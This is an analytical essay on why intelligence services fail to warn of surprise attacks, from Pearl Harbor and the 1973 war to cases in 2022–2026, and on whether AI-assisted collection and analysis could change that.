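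Her claim that Washington did not lack the relevant material is open to challenge. MAGIC carried diplomats' messages, and the diplomats did not know the navy's plans. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* says that American codebreakers could not yet read enough of the Japanese naval code JN-25, and broke it only after months of further work after the attack. *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025) notes that American signals intelligence also had a single Japanese linguist until 1937 and only a handful by the time of the war. After 1945 the US Navy decrypted a backlog of messages from autumn 1941 and found clues to the Japanese fleet's preparations. Faster decryption and translation, which AI can provide, might therefore have made a real difference in 1941.

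Lack of imagination is a less convincing explanation, because American officers had imagined an attack on Pearl Harbor many times but did not expect one in December 1941. An air attack there had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. According to the official inquiry, however, more imagination should have led someone to identify Pearl Harbor as a likely target, and Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, writes that senior officers refused in 1941 to run a wargame of such an attack because they thought it too improbable.

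### October 1973

Israel's evidence in 1973 was much better. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes Israel's information on the enemy's moves and dispositions as ample and accurate. But AMAN, the military intelligence directorate, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". It came from good sources on Egyptian thinking and had once been accurate, but in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons.

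| 1973 | Evidence | What AMAN believed | What Israel did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Egyptian threats and preparations | War unlikely | Raised its readiness and moved some units forward; no attack came |
| September | Syrian troops massed near the Golan Heights after losing 12 aircraft in an air battle | Syria feared an Israeli attack | Began to reinforce the Golan |
| 1–5 October | Egyptian troops massed at the Suez Canal; Soviet families left Egypt and Syria | Egypt was holding its usual exercise | Put regular forces on high alert and sent more tanks to the Golan |
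| 6 October, early morning | A trusted agent said war would start that day | War was imminent | Called up reserves |

Even the last warning had the time wrong. The Israelis expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m., according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*.

The Americans had evidence of their own. An essay released by the CIA (2012) quotes a May 1973 report from knowledgeable Egyptians that Sadat was serious and that it was naive to think he was bluffing. In September an intern at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, concluded that war was imminent and gradually won over colleagues. The NSA had no authority to issue finished assessments, so on 4 October she briefed the CIA, which was sceptical, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*.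 The CIA's own collection, *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), acknowledges that the agency had concluded the Arabs would not attack.

The CIA's agreement gave Israel false comfort. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, explains that American intelligence accepted Israel's view that the Egyptians were on exercise and then repeated it to Israel, where it looked like confirmation. Two agencies that share a source can make the same mistake, just as one decoy can fool two sensors. Bar adds that Israel had collection methods it chose not to activate until the war began. The people who could have asked for that data thought they already knew what the Egyptians were doing.

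### What analysts already believed

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, generalised from cases like these in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people fit new evidence into what they already believe, and need much more evidence to abandon a belief than to form it. Jervis thought this was partly reasonable. A scientist who gave up a well-supported theory after one odd measurement would make no progress, and analysts too need a theory to make sense of scattered reports.

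Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the starting point:

odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*,

where *L* is how many times likelier the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Suppose an analyst gives war this month a 2% chance, and troops massing at the canal are twice as likely before an attack as in a month without one. The chance rises to about 4%. Five independent signals of that strength would raise it to 40%. But a large exercise also involves bridging equipment, ammunition convoys and radio traffic, so if the analyst attributes all five signals to one exercise, they count for little more than one and the estimate stays near 4%.

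A hundred more photographs of the same convoys would hardly change the calculation. Evidence is far more valuable if an exercise would not produce it. The Soviet Union had no reason to fly its advisers' families home because of an Egyptian exercise, and AMAN had no good explanation for the evacuation. If such an evacuation was twenty times more likely before a war than otherwise, it should have raised the 2% estimate to 29% on its own. An analyst who started at 0.1% would have reached only 2%, and might reasonably still have thought war unlikely.

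The problem in 1973 was partly AMAN's starting estimate and partly how it interpreted the evidence. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Gat 2024, INSS) lists several reasons a state might mass troops without planning to attack. It may be bluffing to win concessions, putting on a show for its public, defending against an attack it fears, or holding an exercise. AMAN decided that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria feared an attack. Each explanation was plausible on its own, but for both to be true, two allied armies had to be massing at the same time for unrelated reasons. Software that tracked such coincidences could have helped, provided its programmers had not built the Concept into it.

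More collection can sometimes overturn a strong belief. In September 1962 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner notes that the United States had sent no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because of a dispute about the risks. When flights resumed in October, they photographed the missile sites, and this settled the matter because such sites have few innocent explanations. Photographs of an army on its own side of a border are less conclusive, because the army could be there for many innocent reasons.

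### Attacks too reckless to believe

Michael Handel, an Israeli-American scholar of strategy, identified a reason why careful analysts may be especially bad at predicting bold attacks. In his words, "the greater the risk, the less likely it seems", and therefore the less risky it becomes. When the defender is much stronger, its analysts correctly judge an attack hopeless and conclude that nobody will try it. The defender therefore doesn't prepare, which gives the attack a chance of succeeding.

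Suppose a raid has a 10% chance of success against an alert defender and a 90% chance against one who is not. If the defender takes the threat seriously and is alert nine days in ten, the raid succeeds 18% of the time. If the defender thinks a raid is absurd and is alert only one day in ten, an attacker with the same forces succeeds 82% of the time.

Israel was broadly right about the military balance in 1973 but wrong to infer that Egypt would not attack. Egypt could not have defeated Israel in a long war of movement, and Sadat did not plan to. He wanted to cross the canal, hold a strip of the far bank under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and force the great powers to restart negotiations. American analysts made a similar mistake in Vietnam before the Tet offensive of 1968. Wirtz recounts in *Theory of Surprise* that they dismissed reports of a planned communist uprising in the South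 because they believed, correctly, that southerners would not rise. They wrongly inferred that the communists would not attempt it. Israeli officers reasoned in much the same way about Hamas's plan before October 2023.

Wirtz admires Handel's paradox but finds it incomplete, because Handel never fully set out the causal steps and sometimes wrote as if only weak states sought surprise. Strong states seek it too, but rarely stake everything on it. The paradox is also of little use for forecasting. Most plans that look suicidal are, and most governments never attempt them, so an analyst who treated implausibility as a warning sign would be wrong nearly all the time.

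More data about the balance of forces would not remove this cause of surprise, and could make it worse by increasing the stronger side's confidence. Better information about what the attacker hoped to gain would have helped only if Israel had believed it. Brenner argues that developers can train an AI to consider Handel's paradox but cannot eliminate the paradox.

### False alarms and warnings that defeat themselves

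People who hear repeated false warnings stop reacting to them, which Wirtz and others call the cry-wolf syndrome. Commanders in Hawaii had been through three alerts, the last two in July and October 1941, before the one that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor. In May 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought war was likely, but AMAN, the military intelligence service, did not, and no war came. Handel later told the American political scientist Richard Betts that in October Elazar felt he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers (*Analysis, War, and Decision*, 1978).

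Listeners have good reason to discount an unreliable alarm. Eli Zeira, who headed AMAN in 1973, later described a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that always predicts peace, and asked which you would believe after the blue one had been right for thousands of days. Betts retells the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. He was right about 96% of the time, but he missed 1914 and 1939, so his forecasts were useless as warnings.

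Faster sorting does not remove the cry-wolf effect, and makes it worse if it produces more alarms of the same quality. Better discrimination between real and false warnings would help, because leaders can justify responding to an alarm that is usually right. A false alarm can also have lasting benefits. During the May alert, Israel moved a reserve tank brigade's base closer to the Golan, and Gat believes the brigade helped save the Golan in October.

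A warning that makes the attacker back down looks like a false alarm, so it may never be clear whether an alarm was false. Betts takes this paradox from Shlaim, who saw that such a success would discredit the analysts who gave the warning. In October 1994, for example, Iraq moved elite divisions towards Kuwait, much as it had in 1990. The United States rushed troops to the region and the Iraqis withdrew. Either the warning prevented a second invasion or Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and photographs of his tanks would look the same in both cases.

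The same doubt applies to May 1973. Egypt's planners had listed May among their possible dates for war, but Sadat later described that spring's crisis as part of his deception. Better surveillance could have shown exactly when Egyptian units moved and went home, but not what Sadat would have done if Israel had stayed calm. Elazar would still have been unable to vindicate himself.

### Pressure from above and the limits of reform

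Politicisation is the distortion of intelligence to suit what leaders want. Shlaim retells a case from the Vietnam War in which President Kennedy sent his commander in Saigon a list of questions, but the commander first received a cable from his military superior explaining which ones to answer and how. His reply reflected the debate in Washington more than the situation in Saigon. More battlefield data would not have helped, because the commander already had plenty and chose what to pass on. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* identifies one source of pressure to politicise intelligence. Presidents need the backing of intelligence agencies to sell their policies because the public trusts their judgement.

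In 1973 AMAN was making its assessments shortly before an election due at the end of October, under a government that had been promising voters quiet on the canal. No one seems to have ordered it to predict peace. AMAN also had a near-monopoly on national assessments. Shlaim found no parallel in the major Western powers and recommended strengthening AMAN's rivals, for example by improving the Foreign Ministry's research department.

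Betts doubted that such reforms could do much. His article argues that failure is inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, analysts and leaders are ambivalent about it, and reforms weaken once memories of the last disaster fade. He placed most of the blame on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. The usual remedies also create new problems. A service that always assumes the worst will call for mobilisation so often that the country cannot pay for it, and may frighten the other side into attacking. Appointing a devil's advocate to argue against every consensus soon becomes a ritual. Giving every faction an equal hearing strengthens mistaken arguments along with sound ones.

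Two cases in Betts's notes show that no single rule for weighing raw reports against finished analysis would work, because a reform that corrected the mistake in one case would have encouraged the mistake in the other. In 1973 officials trusted the finished analysis and disregarded the raw reports. In 1974 American policymakers misjudged the Cyprus crisis partly because they looked at the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis.

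AI could relieve one of the constraints that Betts describes. He recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the relevant intelligence, and a good summary would have helped him. But the CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence* reports his later criticism that "fusion" centres reduce competition between analysts by bringing everyone's information together. That criticism applies to shared software too. If every agency reads the same AI summary, a mistake in it could mislead them all.

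Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026), former intelligence practitioners at an Australian institute, put more weight on speed. In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, they argue that surprise usually happens because governments combine information more slowly than events unfold. This fits the attacks of 11 September 2001, when several agencies each held some of the relevant information. It fits 1973 much less well, because AMAN had brought together most of the relevant evidence by 5 October and still judged war unlikely.

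### Erik Dahl's case for precise warning

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, rejects much of this pessimism. He says in *Dahl Analyzes Intelligence Failures, Successes* (Issvoran, 2013) that "our conventional understanding about intelligence failure is wrong." General warnings are common, but leaders rarely act on them because they do not know what to do. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares failures with successes and finds that prevention needs both precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders who are willing to listen.

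Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then, navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read part of JN-25 and concluded that Japan was about to attack Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and positioned his carriers to ambush the Japanese, who lost four carriers. Midway met both of Dahl's conditions. Before Pearl Harbor, Short and his navy counterpart had only general warnings, and they prepared for the wrong threats.

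Reviewers have drawn different lessons from Dahl's comparison of Pearl Harbor and Midway. One in Strategic Studies Quarterly takes Dahl to argue that information was available before both battles and that the difference was how receptive commanders were. Another, for Air University Press, emphasises that precise intelligence was missing before Pearl Harbor. Both the intelligence and the commanders' receptiveness changed between the two battles, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The two changes were also linked. By Midway, Nimitz was already fighting Japan, and Pearl Harbor had shown American admirals that Japanese carriers could cross the Pacific.

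The events of 6 October 1973 also suggest a third condition, which is that the warning must arrive early enough to act on. The agent's warning was precise, his source was good, and ministers believed him enough to call up reserves within hours. Both of Dahl's conditions were met, but ministers had too little time. The same message might have prevented the surprise if it had arrived three days earlier, although ministers might also have found it easier to doubt because they would not yet have seen the enemy's final preparations.

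Of these theories, Dahl's gives the most reason to hope that AI could help prevent surprise. If warnings usually lack a date, a place and a method, then machines that decrypt faster, translate everything and search every intercepted call could supply those details more often. They would do less to meet Dahl's other condition, that leaders be willing to listen. Precise evidence may make a leader more receptive, but in October 1973 AMAN remained confident that war was unlikely despite already having quite precise evidence of the positions of Egyptian units.

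### Degrees of failure

Ikani grades each case in three areas: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether leaders took it seriously. Each area gets one of five grades, rather than the whole warning being classed as a success or failure. The grades are full success, near success, a mixture, significant failure and complete failure.

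On this scale, Pearl Harbor looks like a mixture of analytical success and failure, because Washington foresaw the war but missed the target. Communication was worse, because only a few people could read MAGIC and Marshall's last warning was stuck in a telegraph office. In 1973 the analysis was a significant failure until the final morning, but the agent's message then reached the prime minister quickly. Israel's leaders responded better than is usually thought. Despite AMAN's reassurances, they raised the number of tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177 before the war began, because commanders worried about what Syria could do as well as what it intended. According to Gat, this reinforcement and the reserve brigade saved the Golan.

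Ikani's grades make it easier to see where a technology would help. Faster translation and searching would have improved American analysis in 1941, and a secure telephone would have improved communication. In 1973 nearly all the room for improvement was in how a small group of experienced officers interpreted evidence they already had.

The scale sets a generous standard for leaders. Under Ikani's definition, a warning can be a full success if leaders receive it in time, understand it and consider a response, even if the attack goes ahead. That is a fair way to judge an intelligence service. But anyone arguing that AI will make surprise attacks rare would also have to show that leaders will act on warnings, because a would-be attacker cares about what the defender does.

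### The attacks that never happened

The IDF's *Early Warning Revisited* observes that most research on surprise has analysed failures. This creates a selection bias, because an attack prevented by a timely warning may leave nothing in the public record. The US Army War College's War Room, introducing an interview with Betts, describes thwarted attacks as far more numerous than successful ones.

Hindsight adds a second distortion. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, adopts Betts's proposition that accurate signals are always somewhere in the intelligence system before a major failure. Intelligence services collect so much that an investigator who knows what happened can nearly always find a report that pointed to it. The same files may hold equally convincing reports of attacks that nobody planned, but investigators have little reason to look for those. As AI increases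 the amount that services collect and keep, future inquiries will find more reports that pointed to the attack, whether or not anyone could have recognised their significance in time.

Gat lists 13 wars between 1904 and 1990 that opened with an attempted surprise attack, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and finds that every attempt succeeded. He rejects the objection that the list may omit failed attempts, because historians know the wars of the twentieth century well. He accepts that an attacker can wait for a better moment, but still finds it astonishing that none failed.

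The frequent success of surprise attacks would be less astonishing if attackers usually went ahead only when they thought the defender was unprepared. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments planned 40 surprise attacks, warning led the defenders to mobilise in 27 cases, and all 27 attackers gave up. The other 13 attacked and achieved surprise. A historian counting only wars would conclude that warning failed every time, although it had worked in about two-thirds of the cases. No one knows how many surprise attacks governments have really planned. To estimate the number, historians would need records of the attacks that governments dropped and their reasons for dropping them, which few governments publish.

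## Surprise attacks since 2022 under dense surveillance

The wars since 2022 are a harder test of the optimists' claim than those of 1941 or 1973 because the defenders or their allies had commercial satellites, mass interception of communications and, in some cases, AI to sort the results. Some build-ups were visible for months, but the defender still misjudged whether, when or how the attack would come.

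### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022

Russia could not hide the force it assembled to invade Ukraine. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that units that had come to Belarus for an exercise in September 2021 stayed there with large stocks of ammunition. By December, American officials counted 70,000 Russian troops near the border and thought Russia could raise that to 175,000. Blood supplies arrived later. *THE PHONE CALL* (Taipei Times, 2026), an investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that intercepted military messages never mentioned an invasion, but some described actions that made little sense without one. By January the Americans knew that Russia planned to attack from Belarus and land troops at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv.

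Outsiders could follow much of this. Just before the invasion, Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues saw armoured vehicles lining up near the Russian city of Belgorod in commercial radar images, according to SPIE's *Satellite warriors*. Lewis had earlier helped find China's silos at Yumen.

Published accounts attribute the warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to satellites, intercepts and human analysts, with no notable role for AI. Defense One's *AI Is Already Learning from Russia's War in Ukraine, DOD Says* (2022) described Pentagon AI tools producing battlefield intelligence for Ukraine, but this was in April, after the invasion. According to The Kyiv Independent, Project Maven had achieved mixed results there even two years later.

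The allies disagreed about what the build-up meant. "We had all the same information about the troops at the border," said Etienne de Poncins, then France's ambassador in Kyiv, but the French judged Putin's intentions differently. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Other European services similarly calculated that if only 10% of Ukrainians resisted, Russia would face about 4 million people, far too many for the force at the border. Their reasoning about the difficulty of conquest was sound, but Putin invaded anyway.

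The American and British services made the opposite mistake. They correctly predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall quickly, partly because they relied on the Russian army's own inflated estimates of its strength. This expectation affected military aid to Ukraine. When Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, it firmly refused, which he compared to denying expensive medicine to a dying neighbour. Britain and the United States later sent anti-tank weapons that proved important.

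Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy. Two days before Russia invaded, his security council rejected martial law, which the army's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, needed to reposition his troops legally. Zaluzhnyi moved some units without it the evening before the invasion. Ukrainian planners had expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, and Russian troops north of Kyiv initially outnumbered Ukrainian troops 12 to 1. One Ukrainian intelligence general still defends Zelensky's silence, arguing that an early alarm might have sent millions fleeing and caused the country to collapse. Nobody can test that argument, but it shows that a leader may have reasons to ignore even a warning he partly believes.

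Gustafson and colleagues conclude that Russia achieved some tactical surprise but no strategic surprise, which they define as an unexpected attack that lets the attacker destroy a sizeable part of the enemy's forces. Most of Ukraine's army did survive the initial attack. But Ukraine's government was strategically surprised under Betts's broader definition, because it was wrong about whether a full invasion would come and where.

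The case also counts against the idea that exposure deters attackers. Washington and London published more intelligence than at any time in decades, including Russia's plan to install a puppet government. As CSIS notes, the disclosures helped rally allies and discredit Russian cover stories but did not stop the invasion.

### Hamas's attack on Israel, 7 October 2023

Gaza is only about 365 square kilometres, and Israel watched it with cameras, sensors in the border fence and extensive phone interception. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, also used AI. About 5,500 attackers nevertheless crossed through 114 breaches in the fence under a barrage of 3,889 rockets, according to Israeli army figures reported by JNS. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

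An inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found that Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). The army's inquiry found that officers had considered the plan unrealistic, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. In the months before the attack, some military intelligence analysts began to think that Hamas was treating the plan as a working one, but their view did not reach senior officials.

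Israel had other warnings in 2023. Young soldiers who monitored the border cameras reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on model tanks and border posts. An analyst noticed that a day-long Hamas exercise matched the stolen plan. CSIS adds that the unit responsible for challenging accepted views issued four warnings of a confrontation, and Egypt told Israel to expect "something big".

The final hours followed the same pattern:

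- From the evening of 5 October, Hamas members gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards. Agents dismissed this because a similar number had come on a year earlier and no attack had followed.
- At 1 a.m. on 7 October, Shin Bet reported emergency preparations by Hamas but judged that it did not want an escalation.
- At 3.03 a.m., Shin Bet told the other security services that the SIM cards and other signs could point to an attack.
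- At about 4.30 a.m., it sent a small team south to deal with a possible infiltration.
- At 6.29 a.m., the attack began.

This warning would have been hard to automate, because a program trained on past SIM card activations would have had an example from the year before labelled harmless. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that there were also reassuring signs that night and that senior officers saw only part of the evidence. According to its own inquiry, the army failed to raise the alert partly because it wanted to protect valuable intelligence sources. Good access to an enemy's communications can thus make a defender slower to react, because a visible reaction might reveal the access.

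Researchers and army investigators still disagree about how much technology was to blame. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that Israel relied too much on technical collection, including AI, and too little on human sources. They think Hamas probably exploited this by saying on monitored phones what the listeners expected to hear. Roni Numa, a retired general who led a later army inquiry, also blamed reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). But JNS reported that an earlier panel, led by another retired general, Sami Turgeman, found no lack of information and said that the direct intelligence Israel held "could and should have led to an alert". These findings are compatible, because technical systems collected plenty of information but the army had lost some of the people who knew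 Hamas's language and thinking well enough to interpret it.

Politics also mattered. Jones and Pinfold trace the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas to the government's policy of buying calm in Gaza. They count 32 army battalions in the West Bank on the eve of the attack but only two around Gaza. Hanauer and Connell (2024) state their explanation in their title, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*.

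The attack was a strategic surprise by any common definition. Bar calls it a "situational" surprise, meaning that it came from a known enemy and that analysts had imagined it but considered it improbable. Because Israel already knew so much about Hamas and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, it could go on the offensive quickly afterwards.

### Ukraine's incursion into Kursk, August 2024

By 2024 both sides were using drones to watch the front in Ukraine so closely that many officers thought neither could mass troops unseen. On 6 August, several Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region and broke through a thin line of border guards and conscripts. Within a week Ukraine's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed control of about 1,000 square kilometres.

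Russia seems to have seen some of the preparations. In September 2024 the Guardian reported on documents that Ukrainian soldiers said they had taken from abandoned Russian positions, though the newspaper could not independently verify them. In the documents, Russian officers warned for months of an attack from the neighbouring Sumy region, and in June they named the town of Sudzha, which Ukraine took in August, as a likely target. Andrei Gurulyov, a Russian member of parliament and retired general, said that the military leadership had received a report of the preparations about a month before the attack, and that the order from above was not to panic.

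Ukraine hid its troops' purpose better than their presence. Russia had attacked the nearby Kharkiv region in May, so the extra brigades in Sumy could plausibly have been defensive. Syrskyi shared the plan with very few people, and many soldiers learned of it only days or hours beforehand. American officials said Kyiv had not told them. No published evidence shows whether AI helped or misled Russia's analysts.

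It was a tactical surprise, since the two countries were already at war and Russia misjudged where the next attack would come. The operation embarrassed the Kremlin and forced it to move troops, but Russia had retaken nearly all the ground by the spring of 2025.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases, June 2025

On 1 June 2025, small drones flew out of wooden cabins on lorries parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under cabin roofs that it could open remotely. Zelensky said 117 drones took part and the operation took more than a year and a half to prepare.

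The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even by the American estimate, the loss was serious, because some of the aircraft were nuclear-capable types that Russia no longer builds.

Russia had radar, air defences, border checks and a powerful domestic security service, but no public account suggests that any of them detected the plot. It had moved bombers far beyond the range of most Ukrainian drones, but this guarded against a different threat. The bombers were easier to spot than the attackers' weapons, because they stood in the open, where commercial satellites could photograph them, while the weapons travelled inside ordinary lorries.

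Only the attacking side is known to have used AI in the operation. The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and guided them along a planned route to the target. The surprise was tactical and came in the middle of a war, when Russia expected attacks on its bombers but not from lorries parked nearby.

### Israel and the United States strike Iran, June 2025

Iran had public warning before Israel attacked in June 2025. On 11 June the United States began withdrawing staff from its embassy in Baghdad and let military families leave the region. Early on 13 June, about 200 Israeli aircraft struck some 100 targets and killed nuclear scientists and several of Iran's top commanders. Drones that Israeli agents had smuggled into Iran attacked air defences and missile launchers.

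According to The New York Times, Iranian leaders had expected an attack if their nuclear talks with Washington failed, but not before the next round, due on 15 June. Some commanders ignored orders to stay out of their homes and usual meeting places. Like the Egyptian exercise in 1973, the talks provided a harmless explanation just as the evidence was becoming alarming.

Israel's intelligence on Iran made the strike so effective. The Associated Press reported that an Israeli intelligence officer involved in choosing targets said AI had helped sift large amounts of data on people and sites, in work that began the previous October. Such analysis helps an attacker find the right bedroom or launcher on the first night. Iran may also have used AI to analyse Israeli preparations, but no public account shows that it did.

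The United States joined Israel's attack on Iran on 22 June. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on the buried nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz. Other B-2s flew west across the Pacific as decoys, and amateur flight trackers followed them. Three days earlier, President Trump had said he would decide within two weeks whether to strike. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran's air defences did not appear to have detected the bombers, although Israel had already destroyed many of those defences. Commercial satellite images from 19 and 20 June showed lorries and earthmoving equipment at Fordow's entrances, so Iran was probably preparing for a strike there without knowing when it would come.

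### Venezuela, January 2026

The American build-up near Venezuela was plain to anyone who followed the news. Warships began arriving in August 2025, and the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* followed in November. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that MizarVision, a Shanghai geospatial company, claims in its marketing to have tracked the escalation "months in advance".

On 3 January 2026, American commandos captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 150 aircraft from 20 bases took part, after months of intelligence work on where Maduro lived, how he travelled and what he ate. The troops rehearsed on a replica of his compound and waited several days for good weather. Maduro apparently took the threat seriously enough to keep changing where he slept, but the Americans knew his habits well enough to find him.

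AI had some role. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists Venezuela among the operations in which AI has been used, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's model. Neither account establishes how much AI contributed to finding Maduro, and the published details point at least as much to human sources and patient observation.

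Venezuela therefore had months of strategic warning but almost no tactical warning. A garrison that expected the attack every night after the first ships arrived would have been wrong on more than 120 consecutive nights. The Americans could choose the night, and they used the visible build-up to make several kinds of attack possible at once.

### Iran, February 2026

The next build-up was even more public. On 20 February 2026, MizarVision published many satellite images of American aircraft in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar and warships in the Arabian Sea, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. AI tools had labelled the aircraft by type and marked the missile defences. FlightGlobal reported that the company also followed the *Gerald R. Ford* out of Crete and monitored the base on Diego Garcia.

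Eight days after that first collection appeared, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The New York Times reported that the CIA had learned that Iranian leaders would meet that Saturday morning, and that the attackers changed the timing of the strikes to hit the meeting. Although Iran knew about the aircraft and ships, and its Revolutionary Guard had held live-fire drills in mid-February, it did not protect Khamenei from the attack.

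The attackers used AI heavily, including the Maven system described earlier. According to CNAS, AI tools synthesised intelligence, helped to rank targets and assembled strike packages. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) says language models also reportedly processed satellite images and assessed intercepted signals. It warns that such systems can produce recommendations faster than people can judge them.

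Whether Iran used MizarVision's images is less certain. FlightGlobal called it unclear early in the war. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* later cited a 5 April ABC News report that US defence intelligence had concluded Iran was using the images to refine its attacks on American bases. If so, Iran, which has few satellites, was getting from a private company some of the analysis that once required a large intelligence service. This probably helped Iran more with targeting than with warning, because Washington was not hiding the build-up.

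Access to commercial satellite images can also disappear. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that during the war, a satellite company popular with journalists indefinitely stopped releasing images of the Middle East. Openly available imagery had let CNN show the damage from an Iranian strike in Kuwait before the Pentagon gave details. A defender who relies on commercial images for warning may therefore lose them when a war begins, or just before.

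### The Strait of Hormuz

The United States was then surprised itself, or at least had planned poorly. Within days of the first strikes, Iran's missiles, drones and boats had halted most commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

Iran had given ample notice that it might close the Strait of Hormuz. It officially named its February drill "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026). American officials had also run many war games of a conflict with Iran, which participants said always ended with Iran closing the strait. But the Pentagon and the National Security Council significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait, according to sources quoted by Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues in *Trump administration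 underestimated Iran war’s impact on Strait of Hormuz*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's account suggests several reasons. Trump may have expected the Iranian government to fall first. Some officials thought closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran, which exports its oil through it. Iran had also left the strait open after the American strikes of June 2025. Planners also expected Iran to use mines, which would have endangered every ship. Iran relied mainly on missiles and drones, which it could aim at other countries' tankers. Its own tankers kept sailing until the United States blockaded them in April.

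Iran's past restraint was also a poor guide to its behavior in 2026. In 2011 President Obama privately warned Iran that interfering with the Strait of Hormuz would bring a severe military response, and Iran backed down. Dennis Ross, a former Obama official, took this to mean that Iran's leaders would not risk their survival over the strait. In 2026 the United States was already trying to overthrow them, so they had much less to lose. Better imagery of Iranian boats would not have revealed this change, though a good political analyst might have recognized it.

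The White House says it was prepared for any Iranian action and destroyed more than 40 mine-laying vessels. John Bolton, a former national security adviser to Trump, also thinks Trump could not have been surprised, but asks why the administration was so unprepared. If Bolton is right, the administration was warned but failed in its response, and if the officials who spoke to CNN are right, its judgement failed too. The consequences were strategic in either case, and in July Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) described a renewed fight over the strait.

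### The cases compared

In the table, an attack is "strategic in effect" if the defender expected some attack but misjudged its date or method, and the attack had consequences for the whole conflict. Pearl Harbor would belong in the same group.

| Attack | Defender's sensors and AI | Seen beforehand | Judgement | Response | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine, February 2022 | Allied satellites and intercepts; no known AI role in the warning | Build-up over several months | Invasion (US, UK); bluff or limited attack (Kyiv, Paris, Berlin) | Some weapons sent; few troops moved | Tactical for the army, strategic for Kyiv's leaders |
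| Hamas on Israel, October 2023 | Cameras, fence sensors, intercepts, AI | Attack plan, rehearsals, SIM cards | Plan unrealistic; Hamas deterred | Small team sent south | Strategic |
| Ukraine on Kursk, August 2024 | Drones and satellites; AI role unknown | Some troop movements, reportedly | Warnings apparently dismissed | Border thinly defended | Tactical |
| Ukraine on bomber bases, June 2025 | Radar and border checks; AI role unknown | Nothing known | Threat expected from long-range drones | Bombers moved to distant bases | Tactical |
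| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | Radar and air defences; AI role unknown | US evacuations, public threats | No attack before the next talks | Some commanders ignored precautions | Strategic in effect |
| US on Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Badly damaged air defences | Decoy bombers flying west | Attack possible, date unknown | Work at Fordow's entrances | Tactical |
| US on Venezuela, January 2026 | Radar and public reports; AI role unknown | Build-up over four months | Threat real, date unknown | Maduro changed where he slept | Strategic in effect |
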